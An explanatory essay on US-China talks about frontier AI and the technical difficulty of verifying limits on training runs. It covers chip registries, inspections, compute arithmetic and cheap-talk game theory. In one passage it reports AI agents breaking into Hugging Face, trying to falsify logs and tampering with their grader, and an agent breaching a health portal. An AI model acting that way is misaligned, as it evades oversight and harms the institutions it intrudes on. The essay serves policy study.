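# International talks on frontier AI: whether they are useful when their commitments cannot be verified

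## What the talks are and what verifying a commitment means

International talks on frontier AI are meetings at which governments, and sometimes scientists or former officials who do not speak for them, discuss the most capable AI systems and the dangers they may pose. The United States and China first discussed those dangers at a high level in 2023, in Woodside, California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). In September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and to open a communication channel for incidents. The American wording, in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), match on these two points.

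Neither government agreed to limit the systems its companies may build, so there was no such limit for the other to verify. Trump said afterwards that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

People disagree about whether such an agreement is worth having. Some think it is close to worthless, or even harmful, as long as nobody can check what the other side is training. Others think that much of what governments need from each other on AI requires no checking.

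### Frontier AI, and why governments fear it across borders

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Which models qualify changes every few months, and governments share no settled definition. Before the September talks, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected the US and China to try to agree on "what defines a frontier AI model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

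A training run is the computation that produces such a model or improves it. A program starts with billions of random numbers, uses them to predict the next piece of a text, and adjusts them slightly after each error. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this for weeks or months. The term also covers a later stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Engineers measure the size of a run by its compute, the number of single additions and multiplications it performs. These are called floating-point operations (FLOP).

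Companies, rather than ministries, do most of this work. When Trump administration officials met the signatories of a White House safety accord on 3 December, the companies present were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). In China, the better-known developers include DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. A government that makes a promise about training is therefore promising how private firms will behave, and it has to find out what those firms are doing before it can tell anyone else. Triolo made the same point about incidents to VOA, the US government's foreign broadcaster, saying that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious ones.

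Four fears have made frontier AI a matter for diplomats. The newest is loss of control. An AI agent is a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, and some agents have entered systems that nobody directed them to enter. During a safety exercise in 2026, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and tried to falsify the logs. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA recounts both cases. The Australian one is clearly a cross-border incident, because an American company's software got into another state's records.

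A person can use a capable model to carry out a cyberattack even if the model remains under human control. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm over Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at breaking into computer systems, had prompted Washington and Beijing to look again at an emergency channel. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* notes that both governments also worry that a model could help people develop biological weapons. An epidemic started this way would not stop at the border of the country that developed the model.

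A government may also misread an AI incident. Suppose a hospital's computers fail and investigators trace the cause to an AI agent in a rival country. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, speaking to VOA, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. The affected government may not know for days which one occurred, and it may have to decide how to respond before then. If the failure affected nuclear command systems, Sisson would want the leaders of both countries in contact quickly.

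### Who talks, and how outsiders learn of it

Official talks, which diplomats call track 1, are between governments. The September dialogue is official, and its leaders, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, can make commitments for their governments. Unofficial talks, or track 2, bring together scientists, scholars and former officials who speak only for themselves. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, dates the center's joint work with Brookings to October 2019, well before the two governments had their own AI dialogue. Participants in unofficial talks can speak more freely because they cannot bind a state.

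Talks can also be bilateral, between two parties, or multilateral, among many. In the summer of 2026, the United Nations convened all 193 member states in Geneva for the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Two governments can agree on more, and do so faster, than 193 can, but they represent far fewer people.

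Much of what the public learns about any official meeting comes from readouts. A readout is one government's published account and may differ from the other side's, so the points that appear in both deserve the most trust. The White House announced in September that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account kept "artificial intelligence", and the ministry later responded that China respected the American wording, which is not the same as adopting it, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制*. Readouts can also differ on more serious matters. After the leaders' May summit in Beijing, the two accounts diverged on commercial details, geopolitics and the next steps on rare earth export controls, according to The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026).

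### Four things that talks can produce

People who argue over whether talks "work" often have different results in mind. Talks can produce an exchange of views, a standing channel, a declaration of principle or a limit on conduct. Only the last two can be broken, because they contain a commitment. A commitment is a public statement by a state or company that it will or will not do something, whether or not the statement is legally binding.

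The 2024 talks in Switzerland were an exchange of views. The American delegation raised the danger of runaway AI, but the Chinese delegation dismissed it as academic and turned to export controls, four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times. The Americans went home disappointed, but neither side had promised anything, so there was no commitment to break or verify. In talks like these, each side instead has to judge whether the other believes what it is saying.

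A standing channel is an agreed line of contact with named offices and a schedule, meant to work even when relations are bad. The incident channel that the two presidents approved in September is supposed to become one. If an AI agent from one country is found in the other's hospital network, an official should know whom to call. If nobody answers, the caller knows immediately and doesn't need an inspector to find out.

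Governments may, however, add a duty to notify each other of incidents, a commitment they could break by staying silent. Such a breach is hard to verify because silence looks the same whether a government is hiding an incident or has had none. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other, so in September that duty did not yet exist in any definite form.

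One example of a declaration of principle followed the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. An army that let software start an attack would break this commitment. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and the two have still to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough. On some readings, an officer who approves a machine's recommendation after two seconds counts as a human being involved, so verification cannot start until the terms are defined.

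A limit on conduct prohibits a party from doing something, in terms precise enough to test. One example is the trade truce between the two countries, which runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If either government raised its tariffs in breach of the truce, importers would see the increase on their next customs bill. The September agreement on AI contains no comparable limit on training.

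### Verification as a matter of degree

Verification lets one party check, without relying on the other's word, whether a commitment is kept. American and Chinese officials know the idea well. After Trump's state visit in 2017, both governments committed themselves to the "full, verifiable, and irreversible denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula" (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump's State Visit to China*). The September 2026 sentences on AI do not include the word "verifiable". Including it would not have settled much, since North Korea had expelled international inspectors in 2009 and the 2017 commitment did not bring them back.

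Verifiability is a matter of degree, and three quantities matter: the chance of detecting a breach, the time the injured party then has to respond usefully, and how much secret information the inspected side must reveal.

The White House document that includes the AI dialogue also includes China's promise to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in both 2027 and 2028. That promise does well on all three. American companies load the ships and American customs officers count the cargo. A shortfall would be visible within the year, while Washington could still respond, and China reveals nothing it would want to hide.

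Suppose both countries promised not to begin any training run above a certain amount of compute. No such promise exists, and the numbers here are only illustrative. If monitoring had a 30 per cent chance of catching a forbidden run in any one month, independently of the other months, the chance of catching it within six months would be 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88 per cent. But detection would take 1/0.3 months on average, or a little over three.

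Whether three months is too long depends on how far apart the two countries are. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind the American ones, so a cheat that kept up its usual pace while the Americans stood still would have closed about half of the gap before anyone noticed. The same article estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese firms could not follow closely behind American work, and on that figure the same monitoring leaves much more room to react. A verifiable constraint is a limit whose breach the other side would probably detect in time to respond. On these numbers, one method of monitoring could pass or fail that test depending on an estimate about which informed people disagree. (Trump himself claims a lead of at least a year.)

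Of the three drawbacks of verification, exposing secrets may be the hardest to accept. An inspector who can confirm what a data centre is computing is also well placed to learn how its owner does it. In September, Trump said of American AI, "I'm not looking to open it up", and CBS News quotes him giving the American lead as the reason. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials see any American initiative to restrict a capability as "a trap". So each side has reason to distrust verification as well as the other's promises.

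### Two answers to whether unverified talks are worth having

The argument against the talks starts from the race to develop frontier AI. Each country gains if it keeps training models while the other holds back, and both know it. If neither can check on the other, a promise of restraint changes nothing unless one of them believes it. In that case it does harm, because the government that believes it may slow its own companies or relax its export controls while the other carries on.

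Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing that any slowdown by democracies "will be limited by the lead" that American companies hold over China, since a longer slowdown would let Chinese projects pull ahead. An unverified promise does not let democracies slow down for longer than that.

Supporters of talks can accept nearly all of this argument, because it is about limits and they mostly want something else. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do within its own system to reduce them. A government that learns how another country's AI agents escaped can tighten security at its own laboratories out of self-interest, without making a promise that anyone would need to verify. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue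 in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to develop a habit of talking before they have to rely on it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. Even so, he told a panel that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure, a step that reduces the danger of misunderstanding without limiting what anyone can build.

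They also argue that somebody has to negotiate what counts as a frontier model, who may inspect and what an inspector may see, and that officials who have never discussed the subject cannot start with those questions. Sullivan described the understanding on AI and nuclear weapons that the two governments reached in Peru in November 2024 as "a breaking of the seal".

The sceptical argument seems strong against promises of restraint that nobody can check, but weak against an incident channel. The claim that talks will lead to verifiable limits is more open to doubt, since talks may instead become a comfortable substitute for them. Three years after Woodside, the two countries have no verifiable limits on training. The Center for International Security and Strategy, which favours sustained communication, warns that strategic competition may overshadow the dialogue unless both governments align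 their policies with their stated aims.

Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough and found nobody with a clear answer. If they would never consider a lead large enough, they will also think any verification system too slow. ChinaTalk's article concludes that the United States does not necessarily need an agreement with China to regulate its own companies. If so, less depends on the talks than either side of the dispute supposes.

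The AI talks are too recent to have results, so they cannot yet settle the matter. China's Commerce Ministry says the first session of the current dialogue took place during the September 2026 consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. On 19 November, Veja reported that details of the incident channel were still expected in the coming days, so the channel has had little chance to be tested in an emergency.

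Older talks have had time to succeed or fail. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear tests from 1958 to 1963 while disagreeing about inspection. A 1972 treaty banned biological weapons but provided no inspectors. The American and Soviet navies discussed dangerous manoeuvres at sea, and in 2015 the United States and China promised not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. None of these cases closely matches AI. Instruments in other countries can detect an underground nuclear explosion, whereas a training run looks much like any other work in a data centre when seen from outside.

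## Why limits on AI training cannot yet be verified

Several of the people who build frontier AI now think the work is going too fast. Slowing it across borders would require the United States and China to check on each other, and much of the equipment for doing so does not exist. In June 2026 Anthropic called for "a global coordination mechanism" that could slow or even pause development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that the company offered few specifics beyond naming agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model and saying that the leading laboratories would need a credible way to show they had slowed. Anthropic's research arm promised to "help build systems that a credible slowdown or pause would require" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

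In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Two months later, Dario Amodei took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes three steps but does not ask anyone to halt training. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they can check whether it follows its stated safety practices. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible".

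The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes this third step as a ladder with four levels, from least to most ambitious: a joint ban on AI assistance with biological weapons, compulsory testing of powerful models before release, a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement (in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors), and a full pause. Amodei thinks a pause is unlikely because compliance would be so hard to verify, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

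On 30 November Amodei gave a figure for the proposed speed limit. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and regulators could extend the wait, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic will try a 14-day wait of its own. It has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of a training run, until January. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in an essay published the same day that his company had slowed its internal development "at a real competitive cost", according to Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*.

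Nobody can confirm either slowdown by looking at the data centres from outside. Evaluators inside Anthropic's buildings could, but the company invited them voluntarily, and Congress has not required it to let them in. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes American AI legislation as largely stalled, at least until Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

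### The Chinese replies

Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to the September essay by asking all sides to take an open and inclusive approach to AI and warning that spreading fear and confrontation would disrupt its governance. He did not comment directly on slowing down, according to Forbes BiH's *Kina odbacuje pozive na usporavanje razvoja AI-ja*. Faisal writes that the ministry dismissed the idea as a scheme to preserve American supremacy, which goes further than Guo's reported words. The Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, did make that accusation, and its editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to Chen in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*.

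The newspaper also accused Amodei of wanting to choke China's development first and negotiate afterwards. The wording is hostile, but he does recommend roughly that order. He supports tighter controls on chip exports and, according to The Indian Express, argues that a wider American lead over the next three to five years could leave more room to negotiate limits later. This gives Chinese officials little reason to open data centres to inspectors in the meantime.

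Chinese experts gave a fuller reply at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said "Development is paramount." Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* adds that Gong urged mandatory incident reporting and wanted the two governments to decide which accidents their new incident channel should cover.

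Gao would restrict only systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Scientists from several countries have called for similar, verifiable red lines. Gao's proposal would restrict developers less than a cap on training, but it would be harder to verify. Large amounts of compute leave traces in chips and electricity bills, whereas inspectors would have to judge from a model's behaviour whether it could rewrite its goals. A foreign inspector is unlikely to know before the company does that a model will cross the limits set for it, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the session, warned that companies may not know this in advance.

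Zhu Youping, a researcher at China's State Information Center, argues in HK01's *Anthropic聯手OpenAI呼籲放慢AI發展？* that Chinese developers already have an answer to American demands for verifiability, because many of them publish their models for outsiders to test and audit. Publishing a model does help outsiders examine the finished product, but it does not let them verify a limit on training, because they cannot tell from it how much compute the developer used or whether the developer has kept a stronger model back.

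### What an inspector would have to establish

If the two governments agreed to cap the compute of any single training run, an inspector would first have to know where the chips are, since a run on unknown chips could not be inspected. The inspector would then have to find out what those chips are running. If the rule concerned what a model can do, as Gao's would, someone would also have to test the trained model.

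Yonadav Shavit proposed an early scheme for the first two tasks in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Software built into each chip would occasionally save a copy of the model weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) held in the chip's memory. Developers would keep enough records to prove which training run had produced those weights. Authorities would monitor the chip supply so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock.

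This scheme is attractive because inspectors don't have to examine every chip. If a forbidden run uses 1 per cent of a country's registered chips, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one chip used in the run. If the run uses 0.1 per cent, inspectors need to sample about 3,000 chips for the same chance. But the calculation assumes that the register is complete, and anyone cheating would use unregistered chips.

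Later proposals are designed to depend less on any one device. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, proposes six largely independent layers of verification. One consists of security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. Anyone trying to cheat would have to get past several layers at once. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that some of the technology has yet to be built or stress-tested.

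### The methods and what they give away

A chip registry would record each advanced chip at the factory and track it from owner to owner. It helps that few factories can make such chips, but companies have already sold millions of them without any international register, and smuggling has made many hard to trace. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the previous year, with a median estimate of 140,000. China also makes its own chips, so a complete registry would need records from Chinese factories. Washington could use those records to judge how well China's chip industry is doing, which Beijing would be especially reluctant to reveal.

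A registered chip can also help show where it is. A server at a known address sends it a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must come from a chip no more than 200 kilometres away. The physics is sound and the method reveals only a rough location, but it works only if the owner cannot copy the key. A government that owns the chip can take it apart in a laboratory to try to extract the key.

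Satellites are the most mature and least intrusive tool. Analysts can use their images of a data centre under construction, its cooling equipment and its electrical substation to estimate how much power the site could draw. Power data may also provide a clue to what is happening inside, because the chips in a large training run often pause and restart together, making the site's demand jump up and down. But these jumps can damage the grid, so operators have good reason to smooth them out, which would remove the clue.

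Inspectors could count the chips, check their serial numbers against the registry and look at how the machines are connected. Such visits have a long history in arms control, but no government has yet let a rival inspect its AI data centres. Inspectors would learn the layout, the cooling methods and perhaps who the customers are, but not what the chips computed between visits.

The embedded evaluators are the nearest thing to a trial of verification. The Indian Express reports that Amodei offered them desks, access badges, company laptops and much the same permissions as Anthropic's own risk teams. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that AI companies have not given them full access in practice, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide and arranging access around it is expensive. Chinese inspectors in California, or American ones in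 Hangzhou, would probably see much less than these evaluators, who work with companies that volunteered.

Chip-level reporting would replace some of the visits. The chip, or a sealed device on its network cable, would record how much computation the chip had done and with which other chips. A well-designed report could be short, perhaps only a statement that no run had exceeded the cap. Getting both sides to trust the device is harder. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected back doors in a chip designed for the Chinese market, and Nvidia denied that there were any. American officials would be no more willing to rely on a report from a Huawei chip. Both governments would probably have to design the device together and then test samples to destruction.

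Re-running part of a declared training run would give much stronger evidence. The developer saves the state of the model at intervals, along with the data and code. An inspector picks an interval at random, repeats the computation and checks whether the result matches the next saved state. Re-running 1 per cent of a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run would take 10,000 chips about two weeks, so the inspectors would need a substantial cluster that both sides trusted. They would also need access to the training data and code, which the developer wants to protect, unless the cluster could make the comparison without revealing them to anyone.

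The mathematical methods for verifying a training run by repeating it are also not yet reliable. The same program can give slightly different results on different chips, so an inspector has to accept small discrepancies, which a dishonest developer can try to exploit. Congyu Fang and colleagues concluded in their 2023 study, *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, that such schemes are less secure than previously believed. Repeating a run can also expose only false claims about runs the developer has declared, so it cannot detect secret ones.

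Whistleblowers can reveal a secret training run without any new technology. An exiled Iranian opposition group exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, before international inspectors had been there. A large training project needs engineers, electricians and managers, any of whom might talk. But whistleblowing is less reliable in some countries than others, since an American engineer can resign and post the reasons online at much less risk than a Chinese one. It may also become less effective if AI systems take over more of the research, because fewer people will know what a laboratory is doing.

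The remaining option is to test the finished model. Developers already test their models for dangerous skills, so these methods are fairly mature, but a test shows only what the model did on that occasion. Amodei says that older models were not capable of significant deception, which implies that he is less sure of current ones. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents tried to break into the program that was grading them. An inspector who relies on a score has to be confident that the model did not tamper with it or perform below its ability.

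### One training run in chips and megawatts

A calculation for an example training run shows which of these methods would be enough to verify a limit on training. The run uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about what Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, has estimated for xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025. The developer wants to finish it in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds.

Nvidia lists its H100 chip at about 990 trillion operations a second, for the kind of arithmetic that training commonly uses. Large runs achieve perhaps 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. The number of chips is then

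5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 145,000.

Each chip draws 700 watts, or roughly twice that including its share of the servers, network and cooling. The whole run needs about 200 megawatts, as much as some 170,000 American homes use. A site like that would be difficult to hide from a satellite, and its owner would have to obtain about as many chips as were smuggled into China in all of 2024, according to the median estimate.

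The same result takes less compute every year, however. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months. That is close to a threefold reduction each year, or about ninefold over two years. Newer hardware also reduces the number of chips and the power needed. An Nvidia Blackwell chip might sustain 10¹⁵ operations a second in training, using about 2 kilowatts in total.

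| The same result in 100 days | Compute (FLOP) | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips, today's methods | 5 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 | 200 MW |
| Blackwell chips, today's methods | 5 × 10²⁶ | 58,000 | 116 MW |
| H100 chips, methods two years on | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 16,000 | 22 MW |
| Blackwell chips, methods two years on | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 6,400 | 13 MW |

Many ordinary commercial data centres draw 13 or 22 megawatts, so a satellite photograph of one would prove very little. The forecast is also uncertain, because Ho and colleagues estimated that the halving time could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months, and their data end in 2023. That range gives anywhere from about 5,000 to 44,000 H100 chips after two years, so a treaty negotiator would not know which number to plan for.

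A cap that stays at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP remains as easy to verify as before, but after two years a developer who obeys it can produce a model that would have taken nine times as much compute when the treaty was signed. To hold capabilities steady, the cap would have to fall by two-thirds every year, and each reduction would bring smaller and less visible sites within its scope.

### What a count of chips would miss

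The same chips can train models and serve customers, but the calculation assumes that a chip is either training or not training. A country with a million declared chips, supposedly all answering users' questions, could carry out the training run above by diverting 14.5 per cent of them. Its electricity use might hardly change.

Engineers have suggested using the network to separate training from answering customers' questions. Conventional pretraining needs very fast connections among all the chips, whereas answering a question needs only a small group. In 2024, researchers at RAND described one version, in which hardware would let a chip communicate at high speed only with a fixed set of other chips. Reinforcement learning weakens this idea because separate groups of chips can run the model's many attempts at a task, communicating only occasionally to receive updated weights and send back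 finished attempts. In 2025, the company Prime Intellect used machines around the world to train a model called INTELLECT-2 with reinforcement learning. This showed that the method works, but not how well it scales, because the model was much smaller than a frontier system.

A cheat can also spread the example run over 400 days. The run would then need about 36,000 H100 chips and 50 megawatts of power, although rivals may be well ahead by the time it finishes.

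Progress in AI research may be the largest gap in verification. Amodei says that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build the next generation. Xue Lan also believes that self-improvement has begun, according to DonanımHaber. If self-improvement raised the yearly gain in efficiency from threefold to tenfold, the example run would need only about 1,400 H100 chips and 2 megawatts after two years. An inspector counting chips would not detect this change.

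A speed limit on AI self-improvement seems very hard to check from abroad. Amodei's model for it is SALT, the American–Soviet talks that capped missiles, but The New Indian Express objects that a satellite can count missiles, while "a rate of self-improvement cannot be counted from anywhere". Amodei concedes that companies might game limits on inputs such as compute. His waiting period of 60 to 90 days is precise, but to verify it, an evaluator would have to know which model each research team was using, and for what, on every day of the wait. Someone based at Anthropic's offices could conceivably know this, but it is very hard to imagine how a foreign inspector could.

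### Why inspection can make a rival less safe

Many of these difficulties come from a conflict between transparency and security that is much older than AI. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) examines why rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though building them often leaves both sides much poorer and no safer relative to each other. It argues that a state must reveal enough about its weapons to assure the other side that it is complying, but the same information may help the other side attack it or gain an advantage.

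On this argument, a deal is possible only if inspectors can catch a serious breach in time with no more access than the inspected state can allow without endangering itself. If they need more, both governments may sincerely want the limit and still be right to refuse the inspections.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers during the Cold War. In Iraq, inspectors looking for hidden weapons wanted access to sensitive security sites, and the government feared that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow it. The fear had some basis, since American intelligence did use the inspections to collect information about Saddam Hussein's security services.

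AI probably raises A and lowers S. A is high because compliance depends on what the machines are computing, and they look the same whatever they compute. S is low because reading a laboratory's training code may teach an inspector how to save a year of work, whereas learning the location of a missile silo doesn't teach an inspector how to build a missile. *Dual Use Deception* (2023), by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, makes the related argument that limits are hardest to agree on when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and it is spread throughout the economy. Both are true of AI.

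The thresholds can change. A trusted device that reports only whether a limit has been exceeded would lower A without requiring the owner to reveal more. Much of the recent technical work on AI verification is an attempt to build this kind of device, but it has not yet produced one that Washington and Beijing would both accept.

### Whether a coarse limit would be enough

Some people think this sets the standard too high. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on the blog Continuations, proposes that the United States and China simply limit how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. It accepts that such an agreement is coarse, but argues that AI self-improvement depends so heavily on adding massive capacity that the limit would still cause a significant delay.

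The proposal would be fairly easy to verify, because satellites can detect gigawatt sites and neither side has to show anyone its code. Small violations would also matter less. If each country were allowed 10 gigawatts in total, a hidden 22-megawatt site would add about 0.2 per cent to that total.

The delay from such a limit can be roughly estimated. Epoch AI has found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year. Combined with a threefold annual gain in efficiency, this amounts to a twelve- to fifteenfold improvement each year. If a limit stopped all growth in compute but didn't affect efficiency gains, a year's worth of progress would take between two and a quarter and two and a half years. The delay could well be shorter, because companies would put newer chips into old buildings and give a larger share of their capacity to the biggest runs. It could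 also be longer, because researchers need compute to discover more efficient methods. If AI systems are already finding those methods with existing chips, as Amodei suggests, the blog post's main premise is doubtful.

At the other extreme is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous advances in AI but let people keep using today's safe applications. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. By the arithmetic above, about 290 H100 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, using 0.4 megawatts. Satellites will not find a cluster that small, so the draft relies on tracking chips and checking what they do,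 and it also restricts some kinds of research. Scher and colleagues believe the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they say that the political will is missing and that further advances in AI could make the plan less effective.

The coarse limit therefore looks verifiable but may not restrain much. The strict limit would restrain a great deal, but nobody has finished developing the verification tools it needs. Much of the research is about options between the two. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, considers several possible agreements separately, which is sensible because a limit on buildings and a limit on training need very different equipment. Baker and colleagues say that researchers must still make significant progress on a list of technical problems before large-scale development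 can be verified confidently. They also want safeguards to stop whoever runs the monitoring from abusing it.

That work takes time, and the governments may not start it early enough. Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* recommends a United Nations process on verification before the next major leap in capability. It draws on decades of arms control, in which seismic monitoring improved while diplomats were still negotiating over nuclear tests. A forum post, *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, predicts that a president will have to decide quickly in an emergency, without a multiyear process to set up a technical bureaucracy, and that a deal with China will have to use whatever methods of verifying compute are available at the time. The current methods are satellite photographs, customs records, spies and informants, which might support a limit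 on very large data centres but not on what happens inside them.

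## What talks can achieve without verification, and how they can do harm

Until better verification tools exist, a government that promises to slow its AI training is mostly giving its word. Economists call such a message cheap talk because it is free to send, binds nobody and cannot be checked by the listener. It can still change what the listener does, and the speaker may care a great deal about that. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) therefore argues that it is a confusion to think a sensible listener would ignore such messages.

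Farrell and Rabin give the example of a job applicant who knows how able she is and an employer who doesn't. The employer has a demanding job and an easy one to fill. If a less able applicant would struggle in the demanding job and an able one would be bored in the easy one, she will tell the truth, and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and the employer can't easily monitor her work, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and the employer learns nothing. Her message is credible in the first case because she gains from being believed only when it is true. Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-signalling.

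Because a speaker can still change course after making a promise, the promise must also be self-committing, meaning that the speaker wants to keep it once the listener believes it. When a woman who wants a friend's company tells him which restaurant she is driving to, her promise meets both conditions. She would gain nothing by sending him elsewhere, and if he believes her, she will want to go there too.

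Governments usually share some interests but not all. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a speaker in this position can still convey something true, but only vaguely. Suppose governments rate AI incidents from 0 to 100, with every rating equally likely, and the reporting government always wants the other to believe its incident was 10 points milder than it was. An exact figure is useless, because the speaker would subtract 10 points, the listener would add them back, and the speaker would then subtract 20. The words "minor" and "serious" can still work. In the simplest version of the model, the line between them falls at 70, so the listener takes "minor" to mean about 35 and "serious" about 85. A government with an incident at 80 wants the other side to believe 70, which is closer to 85 than to 35, so it admits that the incident is serious. If governments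 wanted their incidents to seem 25 points milder, even these two words would convey nothing. A crude scale may therefore produce more honest reports than a detailed form.

If one side's gain is always the other's loss, talk conveys nothing useful at all, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024).

### Two games about holding back

Whether a promise to slow AI training can be believed depends on what each country would gain by breaking it. Game theorists usually contrast the stag hunt with the prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs below are illustrative.

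| Outcome for one country | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 |
| It races alone | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the chance that the other country holds back. In the stag hunt, holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is better when 4p > 2 + p, that is, when p is above 2/3. A government that puts the chance at 60 per cent will race, although it would prefer that neither country did. If talks raised its estimate to 70 per cent, it would hold back.

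In the prisoner's dilemma, if the rival cooperates with probability p, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, and cooperating is worth 4p. Racing is worth more for every possible p, so even a government that fully trusts its rival races. Farrell and Rabin conclude that talking cannot get the players to cooperate, because a promise to cooperate is neither self-signalling nor self-committing.

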